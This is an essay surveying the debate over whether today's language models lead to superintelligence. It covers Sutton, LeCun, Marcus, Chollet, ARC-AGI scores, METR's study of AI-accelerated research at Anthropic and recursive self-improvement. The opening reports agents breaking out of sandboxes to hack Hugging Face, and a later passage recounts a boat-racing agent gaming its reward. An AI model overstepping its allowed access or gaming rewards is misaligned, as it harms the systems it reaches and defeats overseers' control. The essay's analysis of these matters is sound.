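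Agents now complete tasks that involve very long chains of steps. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face on their own. In an interview with Forlini for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (1 October 2026), LeCun blamed leaky and badly designed sandboxes and said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He meant that better engineering would have prevented the attack. But the agents' ability to carry out a break-in from start to finish is also hard to reconcile with an error rate that makes long outputs fail. An attacker can try something else when one attempt fails, so most mistakes are not fatal. Errors are also not independent, because an error message in the input makes a correction more likely.

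Long tasks still go wrong more often than short ones, and the publication Transformer noted that language models are often unreliable on them. The formula is sound, but it doesn't give the value of e or show whether e stays constant. It also applies to LeCun's own systems when they predict several steps ahead. V-JEPA 2 handles this by taking a new camera image after every action, much as a coding agent runs its tests after every change.

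### When a model mistakes its own choices for evidence

One error can also lead to the next. *Shaking the foundations*, a 2021 DeepMind paper by Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, traced one form of this to the difference between predicting someone's actions and choosing one's own.

In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results that leave out what the expert knew. The model correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When the model has to choose for itself, it therefore picks a box at random and predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the true probability is one half.

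The model can infer where the prize is from the expert's choice but not from its own, because only the expert knew the location. In the notation of causal inference, the model uses P(prize | a), the probability of a prize after seeing an expert take action a. It should use P(prize | do(a)), the probability of a prize if the model takes action a itself without knowing what the expert knew.

A second example shows how this can prevent learning. The best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert knows which is best and chooses it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model that imitates the expert tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20% to about 8%. If the model treats its own choice as the expert's, the probability instead rises to 33%, because the expert's choice would be stronger evidence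 than one loss. In simulations, imitators that made this mistake often settled on the wrong machine.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how the same thing could happen in a language model. A user asks about a research paper whose author the model cannot identify, and the model outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. That name becomes part of the input, and because people in the training data who named an author usually knew the answer, the model continues as though Maxwell wrote the paper. A larger model trained on more of the same data would have the same problem. Ortega and colleagues thought the effect would be negligible where the input reveals most of what the expert knew, which limits how much it matters in practice.

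The remedy Douglas and colleagues found is to train the model again on its own actions and their results. In the box example, the new records would contain frogs. They proved that, in a simplified setting, repeated retraining removes the delusion and the agents approach the best possible policy. They also demonstrated the improvement with small transformers in simple games.

Retraining also fixes a related flaw, which they illustrated with a card game. A player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. If a model learns from random players and then imitates the winners, it starts with a diamond only a third of the time, because most random players who start with a diamond later choose a heart and lose. The model itself would keep choosing diamonds, but it learned how often a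 first diamond wins from players who usually didn't. If it then learns from its own games and imitates the winners again, it starts with a diamond half the time, and further rounds raise that share to two-thirds and then four-fifths.

The self-delusion argument counts against pretraining alone much more than against the extended recipe, because reinforcement learning from human feedback already trains language models on their own outputs. But this also partly supports Sutton, since the remedy is to let the model learn from what happens when it acts.

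### Learning from consequences

Sutton defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals by adapting one's behaviour. In his 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, and has no goal in the outside world that would make one answer better than another. A reinforcement learner can find out it was wrong when its action brings less reward than it expected. Sutton repeated the point in a keynote in July, which 金 reported in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验* (2026). He added that good human data is running out, while an agent that generates its own experience gets more and better data as it improves.

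Silver and Sutton set out their alternative in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They want agents to learn over one long stream of experience rather than in short, separate conversations. In their view, the reward should come from effects in the world, such as an exam result or a measured heart rate. A person can still provide the reward, but should do so by reporting what happened. For example, someone who bakes a cake and eats it can tell the agent more about the recipe than someone who only reads the recipe.

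Silver left DeepMind to pursue this at a new company, Ineffable Intelligence, which raised over $1 billion in April, when it had no product. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $5 billion by September and that it wants to build superintelligence with the methods DeepMind used for games.

### AlphaZero and the advantage of perfect rules

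The model case is AlphaZero, which Silver's team at DeepMind introduced in 2017. Its network takes a board position and produces a probability p(a) for each legal move a, together with a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, the program uses the rules to look ahead from the current position. It concentrates on moves that the network rates highly or that it has seldom tried. The share of the search that each move receives gives an improved probability, π(a). The program plays against itself in this way until the game ends with the result z, and training then reduces

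(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small term that discourages large weights. The first part brings the forecast closer to the actual result. The second brings the network's immediate guess closer to the move it would choose after a search. A better network then makes the next search better, so the program keeps producing stronger games to learn from. The second part has the same form as the next-token loss, but the target comes from the program's own search and not from a person's text.

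AlphaZero learned chess by starting from random play, and it used no human games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, it won 28 games and drew the rest. The same algorithm also learned Go and shogi. These results show that a system can far exceed people in a difficult field without imitating them.

Chess is unusually well suited to self-play, however. The rules determine the exact result of every move, so the program can look ahead without error and play millions of games without acting in the real world. Every game ends with a clear result, and the opponent is always about as strong as the learner because it is a copy. A company that wants to train a model to run a hospital has none of these advantages. It cannot replay a bad week, and it would have to choose a reward, which can go wrong. In an early OpenAI experiment with a boat-racing game, the publication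 Transformer reported, agents drove in circles to collect points and ignored the race.

MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learned to plan without receiving the rules in advance. It therefore lacked one of AlphaZero's advantages, but it still practised in games with clear scores that it could restart at will. Self-driving cars show how much experience a system can need outside games. Waymo's system, which can only drive, has covered more than 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones.

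In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an undated interview from after the two founded the company Oak Lab in July, they use the "big world hypothesis" to explain why the real world is harder. The hypothesis is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations for as long as it acts. In chess, by contrast, the simulator is the whole world. In the same interview, Sutton put language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, and both founders called synthetic data "a big mistake". Constantin's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026) reports that they aim to build a system with a trillion weights that learns in real time on about 20 watts.

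Oak Lab takes its name from Sutton's proposed architecture, OaK (options and knowledge). An OaK agent sets itself smaller problems, learns a skill for solving each, and plans with those skills instead of single movements. In *对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026), Sutton compared this with a baby that examines a toy until it has nothing more to learn from it, then turns to something else. He suggested that an agent could treat its own learning progress as a reward, which would partly answer the objection that the world seldom provides a score. OaK is still a research plan. According to *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026), Sutton acknowledged in a July lecture that nobody can build it yet and that AGI might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years.

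In that lecture Sutton also criticised colleagues who treat world models as simulators of low-level physics. He thinks a world model should cover questions like "If I take this job, will I be happy?" LeCun also wants abstract predictions, so the two may agree about the aim. But V-JEPA 2 predicts the next quarter of a second of an arm's movement, which is much closer to the physics simulation Sutton criticised than to the predictions he wants.

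### How defenders of language models reply

The direct reply is that text already records a great deal of experience. People ran the experiments, fixed the programs and wrote down what happened, so a model can learn from consequences it never faced. Researchers have also found partial world models inside networks trained only on sequences of symbols. Sutton can answer that a model doesn't learn from second-hand experience what its own actions will do, the gap that Ortega and colleagues identified.

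Defenders can then point to the extended recipe, in which a model learns through reinforcement learning from the results of its own attempts at programming and mathematics. The remaining disagreement is about how much of a model's learning should come from experience. Transformer described this training as refining how models reason over knowledge that comes mostly from human data, whereas Silver wants it to produce the knowledge as well. If the share of learning from experience keeps growing, the extended recipe will move towards Silver's position, though it will still start with text.

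Some critics say that no such extension will be enough. In *Situation Perception*, Yuan and Chua (2026) argue that superintelligence requires a system that can build a simulation of a situation, predict the effects of its own interventions, and revise the simulation when it is wrong. This requirement is plausible, but it does not rule out language models. They propose tests, such as whether a system can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, but do not report how any language model does on them.

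A practical objection to this case is that world models are far behind language models. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told the publication Transformer that today's general world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". They need much more data, and suitable video is so scarce that startups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. Language models could reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before world models catch up. But Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave about even odds that AGI still needs one or two big ideas beyond today's methods.

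The critics and defenders agree more about architecture than their argument suggests. V-JEPA 2's encoder and both of its predictors are transformers. The predictor for the robot works much like a language model. It attends to the current and earlier time steps and predicts the next item in the sequence, though that item is the representation of a video frame and the inputs include actions. Assran and colleagues also connected their encoder to a language model, which then answered questions about videos better than other models of its size. A superintelligent JEPA of this kind would show that next-token training was unnecessary, but it could still use a transformer. Silver's approach also does without human text and could use almost any network.

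## The case that neural networks need explicit programs or symbols

LeCun and Sutton want networks to learn from something other than text. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and François Chollet, who wrote the deep-learning library Keras, doubt that a neural network is enough on its own, whatever it learns from. Marcus wants AI to combine networks with explicit rules for manipulating symbols, like the rules of algebra. Chollet wants networks to guide a search for short programs. Researchers call such combinations neurosymbolic AI. AlphaZero is a partial example, since its network suggests moves and hand-written code searches through them.

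### Marcus on rules and variables

Marcus has argued since the 1990s that networks mostly interpolate, meaning they do well on inputs that resemble their training examples and badly on others. His book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) gives the example of a network trained to copy binary numbers, but only even ones, such as 0010 and 1100, which all end in 0. Most people who see these examples will guess that 1111 should give 1111, but the network gives 1110.

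This follows from gradient descent. In a simple network, each weight changes in proportion to the input it multiplies. The last digit was 0 in every example, so the weights on that digit never changed, while the network learned to keep the last output at 0. The network fitted its examples perfectly but did not learn the rule "for any x, output x". Marcus concluded that a mind needs variables and operations that work on any value, and that training on examples does not reliably produce them.

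The example is less of a problem for transformers, because they use the same weights at every position, and attention can copy a token from one place to another, which is close to what a variable does. The remaining objection is that they may not do this reliably on unfamiliar inputs.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy skill at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his formula weights the skill a system reaches on each task by

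generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what was built into the system, experience is what it has been exposed to since, and generalisation difficulty is how far the task departs from both. If one program learns a new game in ten rounds and another needs ten million to play it equally well, they are equally skilled but the first is far more intelligent.

Chollet's argument for programs starts from tasks with only two or three examples. Gradient descent usually needs many more to train a network, but a few can be enough to identify a program, because each candidate either reproduces them or doesn't. The difficulty is the number of candidates, since 100 possible operations give 10 billion five-step programs. If a network could narrow the choice to five plausible operations at each step, only 3,125 programs would remain to check.

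### One puzzle, step by step

Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, with the 2019 paper to measure this kind of learning. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In this invented example, which is much smaller than most real ones, digits stand for colours and 0 is black.

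| Grid | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, input | 2 0 0 | 0 0 3 | 0 0 0 |
| Example 1, output | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 2 0 3 |
| Example 2, input | 0 4 0 | 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 |
| Example 2, output | 0 0 0 | 0 4 0 | 0 1 0 |
| Test input | 6 0 7 | 0 0 0 | 8 0 0 |

A program search might start with "move the whole picture down one row". That reproduces example 2, but in example 1 it leaves the 2 in the middle row. "Move every coloured cell to the bottom row" reproduces example 1, but in example 2 it puts the 4 and the 1 in the same place. "Let each coloured cell fall until it hits the edge or another cell" reproduces both examples. On the test grid, it leaves the top row empty and puts 6 0 0 in the middle row and 8 0 7 in the bottom row.

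The solver needs only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the idea of an object and the ability to count. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a memorised answer is no use.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player receives a 64 × 64 grid of colour codes and a list of legal actions, but no rules or stated goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). It has to try actions to learn what they do and what counts as winning, instead of being given the evidence as in ARC-AGI-2.

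The score depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with people who are also new to the game. If people need h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the agent gets (h/a)² of the credit for that level, up to 100%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that an agent that needs twice as many actions as people gets only 25%, and that later levels count for more. If each level's weight is its number, the weights in a five-level game add up to 15. An agent that solves only the first level, with four times as many actions as people, gets 1/16 × 1/15, or about 0.4%. An agent can therefore make some real progress and still score below 1%.

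### From under 1% to 100%

Chollet reported in December 2024 that GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. Such a small gain from four years of larger pretrained models is fairly strong evidence that pretraining alone is not enough. A preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored 76%, but scores on the later ARC-AGI tests again started close to zero.

| Test | Date | System | Score and conditions |
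|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Best competition entry | 24% on private puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Best competition entry | 91.25% on private puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best frontier model | 0.51% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
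| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

The competition entries had to run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 this year, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads ARC-AGI-3's standard setup with 81.2%.

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, while the adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses it when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for this in July. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. The standard setup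 is better for comparing companies' models, but it partly measures how well a model performs after losing its earlier reasoning.

### Who did the symbolic work?

The simplest reading of recent results is that the sceptics were wrong to think neural networks need explicit programs or symbols. Language models with reinforcement learning and long chains of thought now solve the tests that Chollet built to expose their limits. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human participant on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels.

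Marcus drew nearly the opposite conclusion. ARC Prize had found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models, with logical rules and its own shorthand for tracking the game. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" after nearly a decade of campaigning for such models. The model did better by writing down explicit rules, which supports his view that symbols are useful. But as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, a trained network produced the shorthand one token at a time, without built-in rules for handling it, so the result doesn't support his view that symbols need a separately designed system.

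He has a better case where models write and run programs, because ordinary software then carries out the rules exactly. Zeng and colleagues built a system that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.33% to 95.35% with no change to its weights. The comparison somewhat overstates the system's gain, because the team used a higher effort setting to rerun games with scores below 80 and kept the better score. NVIDIA (2026) reported a similar jump for Claude Opus 5, from a baseline of 30% to 100% on the public games, when the model ran inside a coding agent with lasting memory and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls.

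These systems changed several things at once. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) separated some of these changes by comparing four versions of one agent. The first described each game in words. The second had to write a runnable model of the game, the third also had to simplify that model regularly, and the fourth had to do both and check the model against every recorded observation. In the main study, the fourth version always scored highest, sometimes narrowly, but used far more resources. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, however, the version that described games in words completed every level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. A strong model therefore doesn't need an explicit program of the whole game. All four versions could still run short pieces of code, so the study doesn't show that a network could succeed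 without any code.

Programs without a neural network do much worse than systems that combine the two. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a purely symbolic solver that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with the previous year's winning neural solver, it reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, which is more than o3 scored in 2025 but far less than the systems that now combine a large language model with code. Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) describes one that scored 87.22% by having an open language model write and test programs.

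The extended recipe, which includes tools, therefore already contains much of what Chollet asked for. In 2024, Chollet described o3 as searching over programs written in natural language. This description may be fair, but it makes his position hard to test. If a chain of thought counts as program search, almost any success by a reasoning model would confirm that program search is necessary.

### Could training for the test explain it?

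Companies may also have trained their models for puzzles like these. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) discusses this kind of overfitting and describes a Gemini model that used the usual ARC colour for each digit although its prompt contained only digits, a sign that it had seen a lot of ARC data. Keeping test puzzles private protects against memorised answers, but companies can still train models on thousands of similar puzzles. Faisal reported that a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, so such training may raise scores substantially even without a language model.

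GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the other. Training cannot explain that difference, because the model was the same. Training could explain part of the rise in the standard setup from 7.78% in July to 62.7% in September. But outsiders know little about how the system works, as Marcus complained, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much training contributed.

ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions an agent takes in a game but not its earlier practice, which Chollet's formula for intelligence takes into account. Astra learned a new game in fewer actions than most people, but it may have needed vastly more experience beforehand to be able to do this. The result is good evidence of skill at exploring unfamiliar games, but much weaker evidence of intelligence as Chollet defined it.

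### Can a model with fixed weights form new concepts?

The researcher Yuan Cao made another version of the sceptics' case in 2026, arguing that a model with fixed weights cannot form new concepts. In Cao's view, the model can describe a new rule in its notes, but only with concepts it acquired in training.

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested something close to this. It gave two fairly small models a sequence of 200 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles that reused 25 rules with new grids, and penalized them for wrong answers and for using examples. It then tested them on 100 puzzles with new rules. On these, agents that kept notes had penalties little or no lower than agents whose memory was wiped each time. Storing a program for each rule cut the two models' penalties by 65% and 81% on the old rules, but by only 3% and 5% on the new ones, too little to distinguish from zero. Training the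 smaller model's weights cut its penalties on new rules by 29%.

So notes helped these models remember solutions but did not make them better at solving new problems. However, the trained model learned by imitating a stronger model's answers, and the result might not hold for frontier models. It also doesn't show that a model with fixed weights can't form new concepts. ARC can't test that well, because its designers build every puzzle and game from concepts that people already have. So Astra could master an unfamiliar game by combining old ideas in a new way.

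### Which predictions failed

Marcus's 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* was wrong about what networks would be able to do, but its narrower complaint about reliability has held up better. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports the ARC Prize's explanation, based on 160 runs, of why GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both stayed below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Sometimes a model noticed what an action did but failed to fit it into a general rule, mistook the game for a familiar one, or finished a level without learning anything it could use on the next. Marcus would have predicted such errors, but within months newer models in better setups had largely overcome them on this test.

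He still expects them elsewhere. In September he called the robustness of Astra's world models "THE key question" and predicted many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. As far as he knew, no AI had yet done any of the ten tasks on which he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had bet at the end of 2024. AI now looks close to doing one of them, turning written mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. In November, Marcus (2026) repeated in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that language models are unreliable and added that their makers still struggle to earn a profit. Epoch AI's tests on its own work support the point about reliability, but profits have little bearing on whether networks need symbols.

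Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (2026) repeated Chollet's 2024 remark that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. We can't test what would have happened without ChatGPT, but systems built on language models solved his ARC tests within about two years, which makes it hard to see them as a detour. But he seems right that larger pretrained models would not be enough for ARC, since scores rose sharply only after developers added reasoning at the time of use.

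The ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, says its tests measure the remaining gap between AI and a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. It never treated a perfect score as proof of AGI. In 2024 Chollet suggested that AGI will have arrived when nobody can think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. According to Faisal, the organisation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require genuinely new ideas. Those tasks would come closer to testing Cao's claim. But if most people can't solve them either, a low score would not show the kind of gap Chollet described.

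## The case that today's models are a step towards a successor

Many researchers think today's language models lack something important, but expect them to lead to a system that has it. They disagree about how much is missing, and about whether people or the models themselves will find it.

### A few missing ideas

Hassabis is near the optimistic end of this group, since he gives even odds that AGI needs one or two more big ideas, which leaves a good chance that it needs none. Sutskever expects a new age of research partly because he thinks models generalise much worse than people do. When Jerry Tworek was at OpenAI, he believed that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing piece, and in 2024 he thought AGI might arrive the following year. He no longer thinks so, according to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026).

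Tworek argues that scores rise because researchers design training tasks around the abilities they want, then test the model on similar tasks. Users bring vaguer problems, in combinations that nobody trained the model for. When it fails, people have to collect the failures and train it again, so in his view the laboratory is still doing the learning. He also considers reinforcement learning only one way to learn from experience. Learning to kick a ball is much like reinforcement learning, because a person tries, watches where the ball goes and adjusts. But someone learning mathematics may read a definition and think about it until it fits with other things they know, without any reward or thousands of repetitions.

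Tworek's doubts are worth taking seriously because he watched the method scale from the inside, but he now has a commercial interest in the alternative. He and Rohan Anil, who helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini models, founded Core Automation to build a system that keeps learning after deployment. They call it a next-generation architecture, though it could still use the transformer. Genewein and colleagues would probably call it an evolution of the current paradigm, because they classify learning after deployment that way.

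Progress is easier to forecast if the missing ideas are small improvements than if they amount to a new paradigm. According to Genewein and colleagues, most past gains from better algorithms came from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. If the missing ideas are also small changes, they may arrive at a fairly steady rate. There is no similar record from which to forecast a new paradigm. Genewein and colleagues also report a consensus that present methods fall short even of AGI. This implies that larger pretraining runs alone won't be enough, but not which kind of idea is missing.

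Researchers expressed similar doubts in a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Respondents could have taken that phrase to mean a bigger GPT-4 or teams of agents trained by reinforcement learning, so they may have been answering different questions. The survey also came before most of the progress in reasoning models, so it is poor evidence of what researchers believe now.

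### How limited models could find what they lack

Someone can agree with Tworek about what is missing and still expect superintelligence soon, if models that learn poorly can do the research that makes their successors learn well. Patel (2026) made this argument in November in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

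His argument starts from the fact that AI research has measures a computer can check, such as whether a new training method lowers the loss on text held back from training. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, added measures that do not depend on any one method. Researchers could test how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or count how many open mathematical problems it solves. They could also train a model only on data from before 1700 and measure how long it takes to work out general relativity.

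The next premise is that models are already very good at well-scoped problems, which have a clear goal and a way to recognise success. In 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school mathematics competition, and in 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that there is very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel thinks this is much less of a handicap in AI research. Mathematicians want proofs largely for the understanding they bring, whereas an AI company mainly wants a method that makes training cheaper or the model smarter.

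Patel gives the transformer as an example, relaying an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that someone could have invented it two years earlier. Before 2017, many researchers had recognised attention as a way to train in parallel and carry information across long sequences. If Douglas is right, a persistent system that knew the whole literature might have invented the transformer sooner.

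Finally, Patel argues that better ways of learning carry over to other fields. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also works well for predicting text and generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs. An AI that was good only at machine learning research could therefore produce a successor that was better at nearly everything. Patel imagines it making as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6.

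The AI Futures Project has names for the two ends of this process, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) by Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI. A "superhuman AI researcher" can take over AI research, and a "top-expert-dominating AI" could do all white-collar work. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below half.

This argument depends mostly on the claim that learning methods carry over, and Patel's examples are skewed in its favour because the transformer and reasoning models became famous for being so widely useful. A fairer test would also count the many changes that helped on one benchmark and nowhere else. As for the held-out loss, AI researchers could lower it for years without producing a system that learns on the job. The unfamiliar video game is a better measure for this purpose because it tests learning directly.

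### What METR found at Anthropic

Patel also pointed to evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. By Anthropic's own count, its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's research and development work in August, compared with under 1% in February. The best outside evidence comes from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. Its researchers spent 11 weeks between August and October examining Anthropic's work. They reviewed internal data on models, computation and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

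Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain this. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

These numbers are quite uncertain. Estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and including other companies' models gives 1.4 times. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot check how METR arrived at 80%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted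 that the released models alone are consistent with progress having jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. Scores from unreleased models make that explanation hard to maintain.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates how much AI would have to help researchers to double the overall pace of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Progress comes partly from more training computation and partly from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year, and computation still does. To double the total from two units to four, methods must now contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast.

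Finding better methods takes both labour and computation for experiments. Cotra assumed that they matter equally, which makes the rate of discovery proportional to

√(labour × experiment computation)

If the computation stays the same, tripling the rate takes nine times the labour. Cotra first estimated four to nine times, then raised her estimate to about ten because each improvement is harder to find than the last and Anthropic has been using up the easy ones faster. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about twelve times.

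The answer depends on the assumption of equal weights. If labour had a weight of one third, the rate of discovery would grow with the cube root of labour, and the same tripling would take 27 times the labour. That is more than twice what the staff reported, so it would be harder to believe that AI caused most of the acceleration.

METR's finding is fairly good evidence that today's models speed up the development of similar models. It is weaker evidence that they can come up with a missing idea, because much of the data comes from tasks with clear answers. A company could work twice as fast on such tasks without getting any closer to building a model that learns from a month of work.

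### Objections to Patel's argument

A reader who uses AI at work every day told Patel that he saw nothing like this. Patel agreed that models are still worse than people at almost everything, and he has argued for a year and a half that they lack basic learning abilities. GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. His argument only requires models to be good at AI research, so their failures in other jobs do not refute it.

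Cindy Wu objected on X that someone has to define the measure before a model can improve on it, and that defining it is most of the work. A vague goal such as "general intelligence" has to become a score that a model cannot raise by cheating. Patel replied that real gains in general ability show up on many measures at once. Using many measures helps, because a trick that inflates one score will usually not raise the others. But most of his measures have clear answers, and they would not show whether a model had become better at running a company or choosing which research question to pursue.

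Wu also argued that good measures depend on data and training environments that somebody has to build. In reply, Patel cited a study he had funded with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, which compared public training datasets and architectures from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better architectures did. The datasets had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate synthetic data, which requires no expertise outside machine learning. An AI that could do those researchers' work could therefore also improve the data. But the study covers only pretraining, and Wu's objection applies at least as much to reinforcement learning, where building a good environment for training a model in law or engineering may require people who know the job. Some sceptics add that real problems come only from slow contact with the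 world, which an automated laboratory in a data centre would mostly lack.

Experiments are also slow, no matter how fast the researchers think. Cotra's formula partly accounts for this, since a hundred times the labour with the same computation gives only ten times the rate of discovery. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

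Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, doubted that even fully automated research would run away. Naam, a futurist and novelist, estimated that the feedback from better AI to faster improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. A simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose each improvement in AI leads to a further improvement r times as large. The total effect of the first one is then

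1 + r + r² + r³ + …

which equals 1/(1 − r) if r is less than 1. On this model, Naam's estimate corresponds to an r between 0.1 and 0.2, and the feedback adds only 11% to 25% to the progress that would have happened anyway. If r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit.

Part of Naam's case in September was that AI progress showed no runaway acceleration. METR's finding weakens that part, but it does not show that r has reached 1, because a company can work at twice its old pace without speeding up further. Naam also noted that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

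Ege Erdil made a related point in his debate with Kokotajlo, which Patel hosted. Erdil asked whether better AIs could keep getting more out of a fixed stock of computation and a roughly fixed amount of real data, over many orders of magnitude, before the process fizzled out. He thinks there is too little evidence for this, so he gives it only a 10–20% chance in the next three years. His median date for full automation is 2040. But he expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed.

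The way today's models learn may also slow the process. A model might think a hundred times faster than a person, yet it acquires deep new skills only when developers train the next version. If that takes two months, a copy running nonstop does the equivalent of almost 17 years of human thinking between updates, with only its notes to preserve what it has learned. Models could then automate the whole job of training their successors and still improve no faster than new versions appear. Self-improvement this slow might not bring the decisive invention much sooner than human researchers would have.

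How serious this is depends on what has to be invented. If inventing a way for models to learn on the job requires a kind of insight that no current model has, 17 years of fast thinking may achieve little. But if Douglas is right about the transformer, the next big idea could be another combination of known ideas, the kind models seem best at finding.

### Many copies of a model that is only human-level

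A company may not need a model that learns better to reach ASI if it can run enough copies of the models it has. Genewein and colleagues treat large collectives of agents as one of their four routes to ASI, and their definition allows a collective to qualify. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year for a decade, a company could then run ten billion copies of a model for every copy it can run today, which is more copies than there are people. A more cautious assumption is that the cost of a fixed amount of AI work falls to a quarter of its previous level each year. Work that costs $1 billion now would then cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

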